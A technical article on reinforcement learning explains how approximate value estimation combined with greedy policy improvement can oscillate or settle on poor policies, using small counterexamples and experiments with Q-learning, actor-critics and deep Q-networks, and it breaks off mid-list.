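# When approximate evaluation and greedy improvement fail: the guarantees that counterexamples rule out in reinforcement learning, and the proposed remedies

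## Evaluation, greedy improvement and approximation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, can learn from rewards which actions to take. Many of its methods repeatedly estimate how good the current way of acting is and then switch to the actions that the estimates rank highest. If the computer can hold a separate, exact estimate for every situation, this loop provably ends at the best possible behaviour. Practical problems usually have too many situations for that, so the estimates have to share storage, which makes them approximate, and the proofs no longer apply. Researchers have constructed small problems in which the loop cycles forever or settles on the worst behaviour available.

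### States, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and of the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

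G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The state value v_π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and follows π only afterwards. Since the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state, the values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) v_π(s′) ]

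Here r(s, a) is the expected reward and p(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The values of an optimal policy satisfy the same equation with a maximum over actions instead of the average.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the definitions with a column of five cells. The top and bottom cells end the episode. In the three cells between them, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, the agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Take γ = 0.9 and the policy that always moves down. Cell 3 has value 1, cell 2 has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and cell 1 has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving up from cell 3 has an action value of 0.81, because the agent then returns through cell 2 and collects the same reward two steps later.

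### Policy iteration and value iteration

Dynamic programming methods compute a policy from known transition probabilities and rewards. One of them, policy iteration, alternates two steps. Evaluation solves the current policy's Bellman equation, a linear system with one unknown per state. Greedification then switches to a policy that takes, in each state, the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted value of the next state. If the corridor agent starts with "always up" and keeps its current action whenever two actions tie, policy iteration runs as follows.

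| Round | Policy in cells 1, 2, 3 | Values of cells 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, up, up | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | up, up, down | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | up, down, down | 0, 0.9, 1 |
| 4 | down, down, down | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

No value falls from one row to the next, and this holds in general. Murphy gives a short proof. If the agent follows the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one, its expected return from every state is at least the old value, because the new policy's action maximises this return. By the same argument, two steps of the new policy are at least as good as one, three are at least as good as two, and in the limit the agent follows the new policy throughout. Each round strictly improves the policy until it is greedy for its own values, and therefore optimal. This takes finitely many rounds because a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies (eight in the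 corridor).

The proof assumes that the values are correct in every state. To compare "up" with "down" in cell 2, greedification uses the values of both cell 1 and cell 3, even though an agent that moves down from cell 2 never enters cell 1.

Value iteration, the other main method, repeatedly applies the maximising form of the Bellman equation to a running estimate, without first completing a full evaluation. Starting from zeros, the corridor estimates become (0, 0, 1), then (0, 0.9, 1), then (0.81, 0.9, 1). The largest error shrinks from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 to 0. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An update with this property is a contraction, and repeating it leads to a single fixed point from any starting estimate.

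### Learning from samples

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate values from experience. Monte Carlo evaluation waits until the episode ends and moves the estimate V(s) a fraction η of the way towards the return G that actually followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ G − V(s) ]

Such returns add up many random rewards, so they vary a lot from one episode to the next. Temporal-difference learning updates after a single step and lets the existing estimate for the next state stand in for the rest of the return:

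V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Bootstrapping means updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. It reduces variance and lets the learner use each transition immediately, but errors in one estimate pass into others.

To choose actions without a model the agent needs action values, and two algorithms learn these by temporal differences. Sarsa takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, and uses the action a′ that the agent will really take next:

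Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning puts the best-looking next action in its place, whether or not the agent takes it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa is therefore an on-policy method, which evaluates the policy that generates its data. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about greedy behaviour from data that another policy generated. Both need exploration, often through an ε-greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. In Murphy's run of Q-learning on the corridor, with η = 1, the first episode to reach the bottom sets the estimate for "down" in cell 3 to 1. The second sets the estimate for "down" in cell 2 to 0.9, and the third sets it in cell 1 to 0.81, so the reward's effect on the estimates moves back one cell per episode.

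Actor-critic methods store the policy in its own parameters. The critic estimates values by Monte Carlo or temporal-difference methods, and the actor shifts probability towards actions whose estimated values are above average. The policy changes gradually, but the estimates still determine the direction of the change.

These learning methods also have guarantees when the values are stored in a table with one entry per state and action. Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal action values if the agent visits all state-action pairs often enough and the step sizes gradually go to zero (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019, *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*). Sarsa's estimates also converge to these values if the agent keeps exploring every pair but its policy becomes greedy in the limit. The visiting condition matters even for a table because, as Achiam and colleagues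 point out, the estimate of a pair that is missing from the data never moves from its initial value, and bootstrapping carries that error to the pairs that lead to it.

### Approximation and the error it minimises

Function approximation represents values with fewer parameters than there are states, so states share estimates. The approximator may be a neural network or a weighted sum of features. The simplest form is state aggregation, which gives every state in a group the same value. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, argue that popular benchmarks hide how much approximation matters. An Atari 2600 game typically occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while agents of the time could use over 4,000 kilobytes of network parameters. Agents for more demanding tasks will probably face worlds much larger than their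 capacity.

If an approximator cannot fit every state, something has to decide which errors count most. For on-policy methods it is the on-policy distribution μ_π(s), which says how often the agent visits state s when it follows π. In tasks with episodes it equals the expected number of time steps spent in s divided by the expected length of an episode. Evaluation then looks for the parameters θ that minimise the visit-weighted squared error:

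Σ_s μ_π(s) ( v̂(s; θ) − v_π(s) )²

where v̂(s; θ) is the approximate value. There is a good reason for the weighting. An agent that learns from its own experience gets these weights automatically, and it spends its limited capacity on situations it actually meets. But a state that the current policy never reaches has weight zero, and its estimate can be anything at all.

Approximate policy iteration alternates this fit with greedy improvement. A value estimate is a fixed point if another round leaves it unchanged. In exact policy iteration, the optimal values are the only fixed point, but this is not guaranteed in the approximate version.

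The corridor shows why. Suppose every episode starts in cell 2, and cells 1 and 3 share one value while cell 2 has its own. Under the optimal policy, always down, the agent spends one step in cell 2 and one in cell 3, so each has weight ½ and cell 1 has weight 0. The best fit gives cell 2 the value 0.9 and the shared group the value 1. These values are exact for both visited cells. The estimate for cell 1 is wrong, since its true value is 0.81, but cell 1 has no weight, so the weighted error is zero. Greedification in cell 2 then compares 0.9 × 1 for "down" with 0.9 × 1 for "up". If the program breaks ties in favour of "up", the agent leaves the optimal policy and moves between cells 1 and 2 for ever, with a return of zero. The next evaluation correctly assigns 0 to both of these cells, and therefore also to cell 3, which shares cell 1's value. From then on every comparison in cell 2 is a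 tie and the agent never recovers, although the weighted error is zero in every round.

This example is limited because it depends on a tie and the approximator cannot express a preference for cell 3 over cell 1. The optimal policy is therefore not "properly representable", meaning that no value function the approximator can represent makes it the clear greedy choice. Young and Sutton's five-state worst-case problem does not have this limitation, yet approximate policy iteration always ends at the worse of two policies.

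### What "unsafe" means

Here, a learning procedure is unsafe if it can replace a good policy with a bad one without any sign of this in its own error measure. This does not imply that the agent has harmful goals. In the corridor, the reward is exactly what the designer wanted, and the agent has no other objective.

In work on policy improvement, "safe" means protected against getting worse. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, observe that approximate evaluation or improvement may interrupt the steady improvement of policy iteration and lead to oscillation. At each round, their remedy seeks the policy that maximises a lower bound on the improvement over the current one. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, describes the same hazard for neural networks and other general approximators, with which many algorithms in practical use may degrade performance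 when they update the policy or the action values. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) traces this demanding standard to conservative policy iteration, which mixes a little of the greedy policy into the old one. It does not class trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a popular and efficient descendant of that method, as safe.

Safe reinforcement learning can also mean that the agent stays within constraints, such as a requirement that a robot avoid collisions. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term in this sense and proves that each new policy can satisfy the constraints from at least as large a region of states as the previous one. Neither kind of safety guarantees the other. For example, a policy can satisfy every constraint and still earn far less reward than the previous policy.

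### How this differs from divergence

The better-known failure of approximate value learning is divergence, where the estimates grow without limit. The classic case is Baird's 1995 counterexample. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the original as a star of six states, in which five outer states lead to one inner state under the target policy, while the training data sample the states uniformly. Murphy presents a later version with seven states and eight weights, in which all rewards are zero and γ is 0.99. The target policy always takes the action that leads to the bottom state, but the policy that collects the data takes it only one time in seven. Setting all weights to zero would represent the true values exactly, yet temporal-difference learning drives the weights towards infinity.

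*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a two-state chain in which state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, again with a discount of 0.99. The value estimates share a single parameter θ and are θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2. With step size η, an update at state 1 moves θ towards the target 0.99 × 2θ, which multiplies θ by 1 + 0.98η. An update at state 2 multiplies it by 1 − 0.04η. An agent that follows the chain spends nearly all its time in state 2, so θ shrinks to the correct value of zero. If the data instead contain both states equally often, θ grows. With η = 0.1 and updates at state 1 alone, θ increases more than a hundredfold in 50 updates.

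Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data combine here, and Sutton and Barto named the combination the deadly triad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states too strong a general rule when it says that any two of the three are safe together. It uses this rule to explain why Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which learned from its own play, succeeded where Baird's example failed. The rule fits linear approximators that evaluate one fixed policy, for which on-policy temporal-difference learning converges, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points to an example of divergence in on-policy learning too. The full triad does not always cause divergence either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes that many algorithms combine all three ingredients successfully, including the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari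 games.

Divergence can ruin a policy, but it is visible because the estimates become absurdly large. In the aggregated corridor, by contrast, every estimate stayed between 0 and 1, and the estimates were exact in every cell the agent visited. The usual remedies for the triad, switching to on-policy data or replacing bootstrapping with complete Monte Carlo returns, do not help either. Young and Sutton use both in a procedure that is even given the transition probabilities, and it still converges to the inferior policy.

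## Three small problems in which accurate evaluation selects bad policies

In the three problems that Young and Sutton constructed, as in the aggregated corridor, greedification relies on estimates for states that the current policy may never visit. The estimate for an unvisited state depends mostly on which visited states share parameters with it.

The discount factor γ also affects how much we can learn about one policy from another's data. According to *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026), the data support conclusions about a narrower range of greedy policies as γ increases, and when γ is close to 1, only about those close to the policy that collected the data. The three problems below are undiscounted, which is the harder case.

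### The procedure and the layout

With known transition probabilities and rewards, approximate policy iteration runs as follows:

1. Start with any policy π.
2. Take the true values v_π and find the parameters θ that minimise the visit-weighted squared error between v̂ and v_π.
3. For every state and action, add the expected immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state.
4. Switch to the policy that takes the action with the highest sum in each state, with a fixed rule for ties.
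5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the value estimate no longer changes.

Step 2 uses exact returns as targets and finds the best possible fit, so a bad result cannot come from sampling noise, bootstrapping or poor optimisation.

All three problems have the same five states. Every episode starts in A, which is the only state where the agent has a choice:

- left: A → B → D → end
- right: A → C → E → end

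B and E share one value, C and D share another, and A has its own. Moving out of A gives no reward. The remaining rewards total 0 on the left path and 2 on the right path, so going right is always optimal. The problems differ only in the order of the rewards along each path.

Let ρ be the probability that the policy goes right in A. Each episode lasts three steps. The agent spends one of them in A and the other two in B and D (with probability 1 − ρ) or in C and E (with probability ρ). The on-policy distribution therefore gives A a weight of 1/3, B and D a weight of (1 − ρ)/3 each, and C and E a weight of ρ/3 each. If x is the value that B and E share, evaluation has to minimise

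(1 − ρ)(x − v(B))² + ρ(x − v(E))²

The minimum is at the weighted average of the two true values. The same holds for C and D, which gives

shared value of B and E = ρ v(E) + (1 − ρ) v(B)

shared value of C and D = ρ v(C) + (1 − ρ) v(D)

The agent has no choice after A, so the true values on the right-hand side do not depend on the policy. Greedification selects left in A if the shared value of B and E is larger than the shared value of C and D.

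| Problem | v(B), v(D) | v(C), v(E) | B and E share | C and D share | Greedification goes left if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 3ρ | 1 + ρ | ρ > 1/2 |
| Two fixed points | 0, −1 | 2, −1 | −ρ | 3ρ − 1 | ρ ≤ 1/4 |
| Worst case | 0, −1 | 2, 3 | 3ρ | 3ρ − 1 | always |

### Three outcomes

In the oscillating problem, suppose the agent always goes left. The fit gives B and D their true values, 0 and 1. C shares D's value, so right appears to be worth 1 and left 0, and greedification switches the policy to right. The fit then gives C and E their true values, 2 and 3. B shares E's value, so left appears to be worth 3 and right 2, and greedification switches the policy back to left. The loop has no fixed point and alternates forever between returns of 0 and 2, much like the oscillation Gordon observed in Sarsa in 1996.

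In the problem with two fixed points, each policy looks best under its own evaluation. If the agent always goes left, B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. C is also assigned −1, so the agent keeps going left. If the agent always goes right, C is worth 2 and E is worth −1. B is also assigned −1, so the agent keeps going right. The outcome therefore depends on the starting policy. An agent that starts by choosing left and right with equal probability ends at the optimal policy. One that starts by going right 20% of the time has an expected return of 0.4, which a single round of greedy improvement permanently reduces to 0.

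The worst-case problem combines the left path of the problem with two fixed points and the right path of the oscillating one. If the agent starts with the optimal policy, always right, the fit is exact for the three states it visits: 2 for A, 2 for C and 3 for E. B also gets 3 because it shares E's value. Left therefore looks better than right, by 3 to 2, and greedification switches to left. The next fit is exact for A, B and D, with values of 0, 0 and −1. C now gets −1 because it shares D's value, so left still looks better, and the loop has reached its only fixed point. Starting with a mixed policy leads to the same result. For every ρ, the shared values are 3ρ and 3ρ − 1, so left's value is always higher by exactly 1, and the loop reaches the inferior policy after one round.

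Exploration does not help either. With ρ = 1/2, the agent visits both paths equally often, and the shared values are 1.5 and 0.5. Left still has the higher estimate, although every state now has positive weight. Missing data are therefore only part of the problem. The other part is that two states with very different true values share an estimate, and the decision in A depends on the difference between such estimates.

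### Why the order of the rewards matters

Subtracting the two shared values shows which rewards influence the decision. The difference v(B) − v(D) is the reward for the move from B to D, and v(C) − v(E) is the reward for the move from C to E. Left's apparent lead over right is therefore

(1 − ρ) × reward from B to D − ρ × reward from C to E

The lead does not depend on the last reward on each path. In the worst-case problem, the agent gets 1 for moving from B to D and −1 for moving from C to E, so the lead is (1 − ρ) + ρ = 1. In the oscillating problem, both middle rewards are −1, and the lead is 2ρ − 1. In the problem with two fixed points, the middle rewards are 1 and 3, and the lead is 1 − 4ρ.

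This happens because an agent that always goes right values B as if it were E, the state after C on its own path. In the worst-case problem, the step from C to E gives a reward of −1, so E is worth more than C. Going left therefore seems to avoid this penalty and still lead to the final reward of 3, which the left path does not have.

If the rewards on the left path are −1 and then 1, and those on the right path are 3 and then −1, approximate policy iteration chooses right for every ρ. This policy is optimal, but the method still does not compare the two paths' total rewards. Good performance on one problem of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another.

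### A loss of any size

Young and Sutton state that the final policy can be arbitrarily bad. They do not spell out a scaled version of the worst-case problem, so the following one is worked out here from the formula for the shared values. Leave the left path as it is, and let the right path have v(C) = M and v(E) = M + 1. Only the final reward on the right path changes, from 3 to M + 1. The shared values become

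B and E: ρ(M + 1)

C and D: ρM − (1 − ρ) = ρ(M + 1) − 1

Left still leads by 1 for every ρ. The agent gets a return of 0 when it could have gotten M, which can be arbitrarily large. The original problem is the case M = 2.

The loss grows even relative to the range of the rewards, whereas multiplying all rewards by a constant would increase the loss only by changing the units. The rewards run from −1 to M + 1, a range of M + 2, so the agent loses M/(M + 2) of the range. This fraction is one half in the original problem and 98% for M = 98.

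The visit-weighted evaluation error is zero for both deterministic policies, whatever M is, so it cannot be used to detect the failure. If the agent always goes right, the fit is exact for A, C and E, and if it always goes left, the fit is exact for A, B and D. Mixed policies have a nonzero error. In the original problem it equals 6ρ(1 − ρ), which peaks at 1.5 when ρ = 1/2. Greedification always produces a deterministic policy, so after the first round, approximate policy iteration evaluates only policies with zero error.

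Unlike the approximator in the aggregated corridor, this one can express a clear preference for the optimal policy. For example, it can give B and E the value 2.4 and C and D the value 2.6, in which case the greedy action is to go right. But for an agent that always goes right, these estimates have an error of 0.24, and any estimates that favour going right have an error above 1/6. Evaluation minimises this error, so it returns the exact fit, which has zero error but selects the worse policy. Weaver and Baxter's earlier two-state example shows a similar conflict between accurate values and good choices.

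### Bootstrapping is not the cause

Approximate policy iteration fits its estimates to complete returns, but most practical methods bootstrap. Young and Sutton's Proposition 1, which concerns approximate value iteration, connects the two cases. Approximate value iteration runs the same loop as approximate policy iteration but replaces the target v_π(s) with a maximum over actions, computed from the current estimates.

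The proposition applies when, for every deterministic policy, exactly one parameter setting makes the visit-weighted error zero, as is true in all three problems. Every fixed point of approximate policy iteration is then also a fixed point of approximate value iteration. If the value estimate is also a weighted sum of features, as it is in state aggregation, the two methods have the same fixed points.

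The forward direction starts from a fixed point of approximate policy iteration, where the estimates are exact in every state the policy visits. The policy is greedy for these estimates, so it takes the action with the highest bootstrapped target. This action leads to another visited state, whose estimate is also exact. The target therefore equals the true value, and the update changes nothing.

For the converse, Young and Sutton remove all unvisited states. On the remaining states, repeated bootstrapped evaluation with on-policy weights and a linear approximator is a contraction, so it has only one fixed point, which is the exact estimate. Any fixed point of approximate value iteration therefore agrees with the one that approximate policy iteration finds for the same policy.

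In the worst-case problem, suppose approximate value iteration starts with the always-right policy and its exact evaluation. The estimates then develop as follows.

| Round | A | B and E | C and D | Greedy action in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 2 | left |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | left |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | left |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | left |

For three rounds the estimate for A is 3, although no policy earns more than 2. The estimate combines going left in A with the final reward of the right-hand path, and no single policy can do both. This error resembles what Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier called delusional bias in 2018, where bootstrapping uses sequences of actions that no representable greedy policy would take together. Here the false value disappears, but the inferior policy remains. Bootstrapping delays the final evaluation by a few rounds but does not change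 the outcome.

The proposition covers only fixed points, so one method could still have cycles that the other lacks. Young and Sutton report that the two methods also behave alike in these three problems, with approximate value iteration oscillating in the oscillating problem and converging in the other two.

### Experiments with standard learning algorithms

Practical algorithms change their estimates and policies gradually and learn from samples. Young and Sutton argue that making the updates small does not change their expected direction, even if it gives the values and the policy time to adapt to each other. In the worst-case problem, for example, a critic that has adapted to the current policy estimates left's value as 1 higher for every ρ, so an actor that takes small steps also moves toward left, only more slowly.

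The experiments testing this used Q-learning and two actor-critics, one with a critic that learns from complete Monte Carlo returns and one with a critic that learns by temporal differences. Each algorithm ran 30 times on each problem with a step size of 0.05 and random initial parameters. Q-learning explored with ε = 0.05. All three used the same state aggregation as before.

In the oscillating problem, Q-learning's values and policy kept oscillating, while both actor-critics settled on a mixed policy under which left and right appeared about equally good. The formula predicts this balance at ρ = 1/2, where the expected return is 1 rather than the maximum of 2. Changing the policy gradually therefore stopped the oscillation but still left the return below the maximum. In the problem with two fixed points, each of the three algorithms ended at different policies in different runs. A few runs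 of the actor-critic with the temporal-difference critic seemed to reach neither fixed point.

In the worst-case problem, all three algorithms consistently converged to the inferior policy. Q-learning at first moved towards the better policy, then suddenly moved away from it as its value estimates became more accurate. This shift probably took time because, with two actions and ε = 0.05, an agent that prefers right tries left in only one episode in 40, so its estimate for left in A is slow to reflect the false value of B. Someone who stopped the experiment early would have concluded that Q-learning solves the problem.

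These experiments force states to share a value. A neural network can in principle separate any two states whose inputs differ, so Young and Sutton also tested deep Q-networks. The network's input was a single number. State A always had the same input, while the input for each other state was drawn at random on each visit from a region that no other state used.

With two hidden units (intermediate nodes), such a network can roughly divide the line into three intervals with one value each. It can then evaluate A, C and E exactly, but B falls into the same interval as E. To evaluate A, B and D exactly, it has to put C into the same interval as D. The network's limited capacity and the arrangement of the inputs thus recreate the earlier aggregation. Young and Sutton also added a reward of −1 after the first state on both paths. This gives A a different value from the next state, so an exact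 fit has to separate the two.

They compared networks with two and four hidden units, again in 30 runs per problem, with ε = 0.1. The four-unit networks reached good performance on all three problems, although very slowly on the worst-case problem. The two-unit networks behaved as follows:

- In the oscillating problem, the estimates for left and right moved close together. The policy kept switching, and the average return suffered.
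- In the problem with two fixed points, many runs first approached the inferior policy, but every run eventually escaped and reached the better one.
- In the worst-case problem, most runs converged to values that favour the inferior policy. In 7 of the 30 runs, the values of both actions became similar instead and the policy oscillated.

The escapes from the inferior fixed point are the clearest departure from the theory. Young and Sutton do not know whether deep Q-networks can generally leave such points or whether the escapes were peculiar to this network and problem. A sigmoid unit changes its output smoothly instead of jumping, and the replay memory mixes data from several recent policies, so the conditions of the three-value calculation hold only approximately. The comparison of network sizes may understate how well the two-unit network can do in some runs, because Young and Sutton chose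 the step size that worked best for the four-unit network on the worst-case problem and used it for all the other runs. The state-aggregation experiments do not have this weakness, and they show the same failure in the worst-case problem without exception.

### Do larger networks remove the problem?

Two more hidden units were enough to solve this instance. To see why, suppose that every state has its own value, the agent in the worst-case problem always goes right, and its estimate for B happens to be 5. The agent switches to left, learns that B is worth 0, and switches back to right because its estimate for C is still 2. If the next evaluation doesn't change the estimates of unvisited states, B's estimate stays at 0 and the agent keeps going right. With shared values, the same evaluation would raise B's estimate to 3 again.

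But they do not correct every error. If the agent goes left and its estimate for C is −5, greedification will never choose right. Without exploration, the agent never visits C and the estimate never changes, while the visit-weighted error is zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a numerical example of this kind in a small problem about engine replacement. The data lack one state-action pair, replacing an engine with high mileage. If the estimate for this pair is ten units too high, the values of the three observed pairs can satisfy their Bellman equations exactly and still be wrong by 7.36 to 9.00. Additional parameters cannot help here, because the data lack the necessary information.

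Larger networks do make estimates more independent of each other. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) compared value networks with widths from 256 to 4,096 units and found that the wider ones had lower temporal-difference errors on held-out transitions. The paper attributes this to small networks having to use the same features for many state-action pairs, so that fitting one pair disturbs the predictions for others. This supports using larger networks to reduce the problems caused by shared features. But the held-out transitions came from the same distribution as the training data, so the result does not show how accurate the estimates are for actions that the current policy avoids.

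Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined such actions in networks that played Atari games. They trained an agent, froze its policy, and let an identical copy continue to learn from data that the frozen policy generated. In one version, the copy only had to evaluate this policy, with Sarsa or by regression on complete returns. Its error on the visited data became small, but its estimates for rare actions were often badly wrong, and a policy that was nearly greedy for these estimates performed far worse than the frozen policy.

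This is the mechanism of the worst-case problem in networks with far more than four hidden units, and again it does not require bootstrapping. The test is harsher than approximate policy iteration in one respect, because the data never reflect the copy's own mistakes. In a related experiment, the gap between the two agents disappeared when half of the learner's data came from its own behaviour. But in the worst-case problem, the agent always learns from its own behaviour and still fails. On small control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap, which fits the idea that capacity helps, but deeper networks increased it. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that depth favours simpler solutions that generalise too broadly.

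Large networks also couple states during ordinary training. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how training on one batch changes values and actions in states outside the batch. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update to a typical deep Q-network on Atari games changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. They doubt that the cause is the same as in the oscillating problem, because their networks should be able to approximate any value function reasonably well, and networks with more or wider layers changed their greedy actions more often. The changes also continued in Pong after performance had levelled off at an arguably optimal level. Many of them evidently do no harm, and some help the agent explore.

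Larger value networks can also be harder to train. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) enlarged value networks with a transformer architecture, and in one case the success rate fell from 46% to 6%. *TQL* traced the decline to the attention weights, which determine how strongly the network uses each part of its input. These weights had concentrated on a few parts. Once this concentration was controlled, performance improved by up to 43% from the smallest network to the largest. The decline therefore came from a correctable training problem and is not evidence against larger networks in general.

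Enough capacity to represent the optimal values in every state does not guarantee that the algorithm will find an optimal policy. In the worst-case problem, the approximator lacks this capacity, since B and E have optimal values of 0 and 3 but share an estimate. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which the approximator does have it. They ran a variant of the deep Q-network three times from the same initial parameters, which already favoured the optimal policy. One run ended at the optimal policy, another converged to a worse policy, and the third oscillated between two worse ones. The algorithm has to evaluate other policies on its way to the optimal values, and an approximator that represents the optimal values exactly may represent the values of those policies badly.

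Giving every state its own estimate would avoid the sharing, but Young and Sutton expect agents to face worlds much larger than their capacity. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this expectation. It models the agent as a program that runs inside its environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life. It proves that the agent's finite internal state limits it however large it is, and that the environment always has more capacity than the agent. The paper's objective rewards continual adaptation, and it does not study greedification, so the proof does not imply that a large agent will meet a worst-case problem. But it does make it implausible that growth alone will give every state its own estimate. When states share an estimate, the outcome depends on which states the network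 groups together and the order in which rewards arrive, as in the five-state problems.

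## Where Q-learning and Sarsa settle when they explore greedily

Approximate policy iteration finishes evaluating each policy before changing it. Q-learning and Sarsa adjust their parameters after every transition, and with ε-greedy exploration the policy changes as soon as a different action has the highest estimated value in some state. These algorithms may therefore never finish evaluating any one policy, and the fixed points of approximate policy iteration do not fully describe where they end up.

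### Greedy regions and landmarks

Suppose the action values are a weighted sum of features, Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ, where φ(s, a) is the feature vector of a state-action pair and θ is the weight vector. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, every θ has exactly one greedy policy. All the θ that share a greedy policy form that policy's greedy region, so the regions divide the whole parameter space without overlapping. Multiplying θ by a positive number does not change the order of the estimates, so each region is a cone with its apex at θ = 0.

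Within a region the policy is fixed, and so is the distribution of the data. The expected update is then linear in the parameters:

expected change of θ = step size × ( b_π − A_π θ )

The vector b_π is the average of the reward times the features of the current pair. The matrix A_π is the average of φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ, where φ′ is the feature vector of the next pair. The expected change is zero at θ = A_π⁻¹ b_π, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark. Sarsa evaluates the policy that generates the data, and its parameters move towards the landmark as long as they stay in the region. Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy on data that also contain exploratory actions, so its parameters are not guaranteed to do this, although they do in the examples below.

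A landmark can lie outside its own region. A learner moving toward such a landmark crosses the region's boundary before reaching it. The greedy policy then changes, A_π and b_π jump to new values, and the learner moves toward a different landmark.

The worst-case problem has two regions, and a learner that uses complete returns makes the calculation short. Let x be the shared estimate of B and E and y the shared estimate of C and D. The greedy choice in A is left if x > y. Every episode visits exactly one of B and E and exactly one of C and D, so with step size η the expected changes per episode are

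x: η(3ρ − x)

y: η(3ρ − 1 − y)

x − y: η(1 − (x − y))

With ε = 0.05, the probability ρ of going right is 0.975 in the region where right is greedy and 0.025 in the region where left is greedy. The two landmarks (x, y) are therefore (2.925, 1.925) and (0.075, −0.925), and both lie in the region where left is greedy. The third line does not contain ρ, so left's apparent lead moves towards 1 whatever the agent does. If the agent starts with x = 2.4 and y = 2.6, which favours the optimal policy, the expected lead after n episodes with η = 0.05 is 1 − 1.2 × 0.95ⁿ, which is positive from the fourth episode on. In the oscillating problem, by contrast, each landmark lies in the other policy's region.

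### Chattering

The oscillation that Gordon observed in Sarsa in 1996 is known as chattering. In his example, the agent chooses between two paths with totals of 1 and 2, and the last steps of both paths share one estimate. Sarsa updates the estimate of the first action towards this shared estimate, so in the long run its estimates do not distinguish the two actions.

In an appendix, Gopalan and Thoppe calculate the landmarks, the points the parameters head toward under each choice of greedy action. Here ε is the probability of taking the non-greedy action. The shared estimate heads toward 2 − ε if the greedy action leads to the path with total 2, and toward 1 + ε if it leads to the other path. The estimates for the two first actions follow the shared estimate, so all three parameters are equal at both landmarks. Both landmarks therefore lie exactly on the boundary between the regions, where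 small random fluctuations decide which action is greedy. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that with decreasing step sizes the three parameters converge to a common value between 1 + ε and 2 − ε, and that this value can differ from run to run. Even if the parameters converge, the greedy action may keep switching, so the policy may not converge.

In 2000, Gordon showed that the parameters of linear Sarsa approach a bounded region, so chattering does not lead to divergence. De Farias and Van Roy showed in the same year that approximate value iteration may have no fixed point. Bertsekas argued in 2011 that approximate policy iteration is generally prone to oscillation and poor final policies.

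Sutton had already listed this as an open theoretical question in 1999. He described the learner as chattering near a good policy, which can be satisfactory in practice, and asked, "What can be assured about the quality of the chattering solution?"

### Several directions at a boundary

The usual analysis of a learner with decreasing step sizes replaces its noisy updates with a differential equation for their average. This requires the average update to change continuously with the parameters, but with ε-greedy exploration it jumps at every boundary where the greedy action changes.

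An example with a single parameter θ shows the difficulty. The parameter moves down at speed 1 when it is above zero and up at speed 1 otherwise. With decreasing steps, θ settles at zero. But zero is not a resting point of the differential equation, because θ moves up at speed 1 there, and the equation has no solution that starts at zero. A differential inclusion fixes this by allowing a set of velocities at a point instead of a single one. At zero it allows every velocity from −1 to 1, including 0, so θ can stay there.

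Gopalan and Thoppe apply the same construction to greedy regions. Inside a region the only permitted direction is b_π − A_π θ. On a boundary, every weighted average of the directions in the adjoining regions is permitted. They analyse Q-learning and Sarsa, and a 2024 revision of their paper adds two components of the deep Q-network: a replay memory, and a target network, which is a delayed copy of the parameters that supplies the bootstrapped values. The analysis assumes that

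- every ε-greedy policy has a unique long-run distribution over states, which does not depend on the starting state,
- no feature is a weighted sum of the others, and
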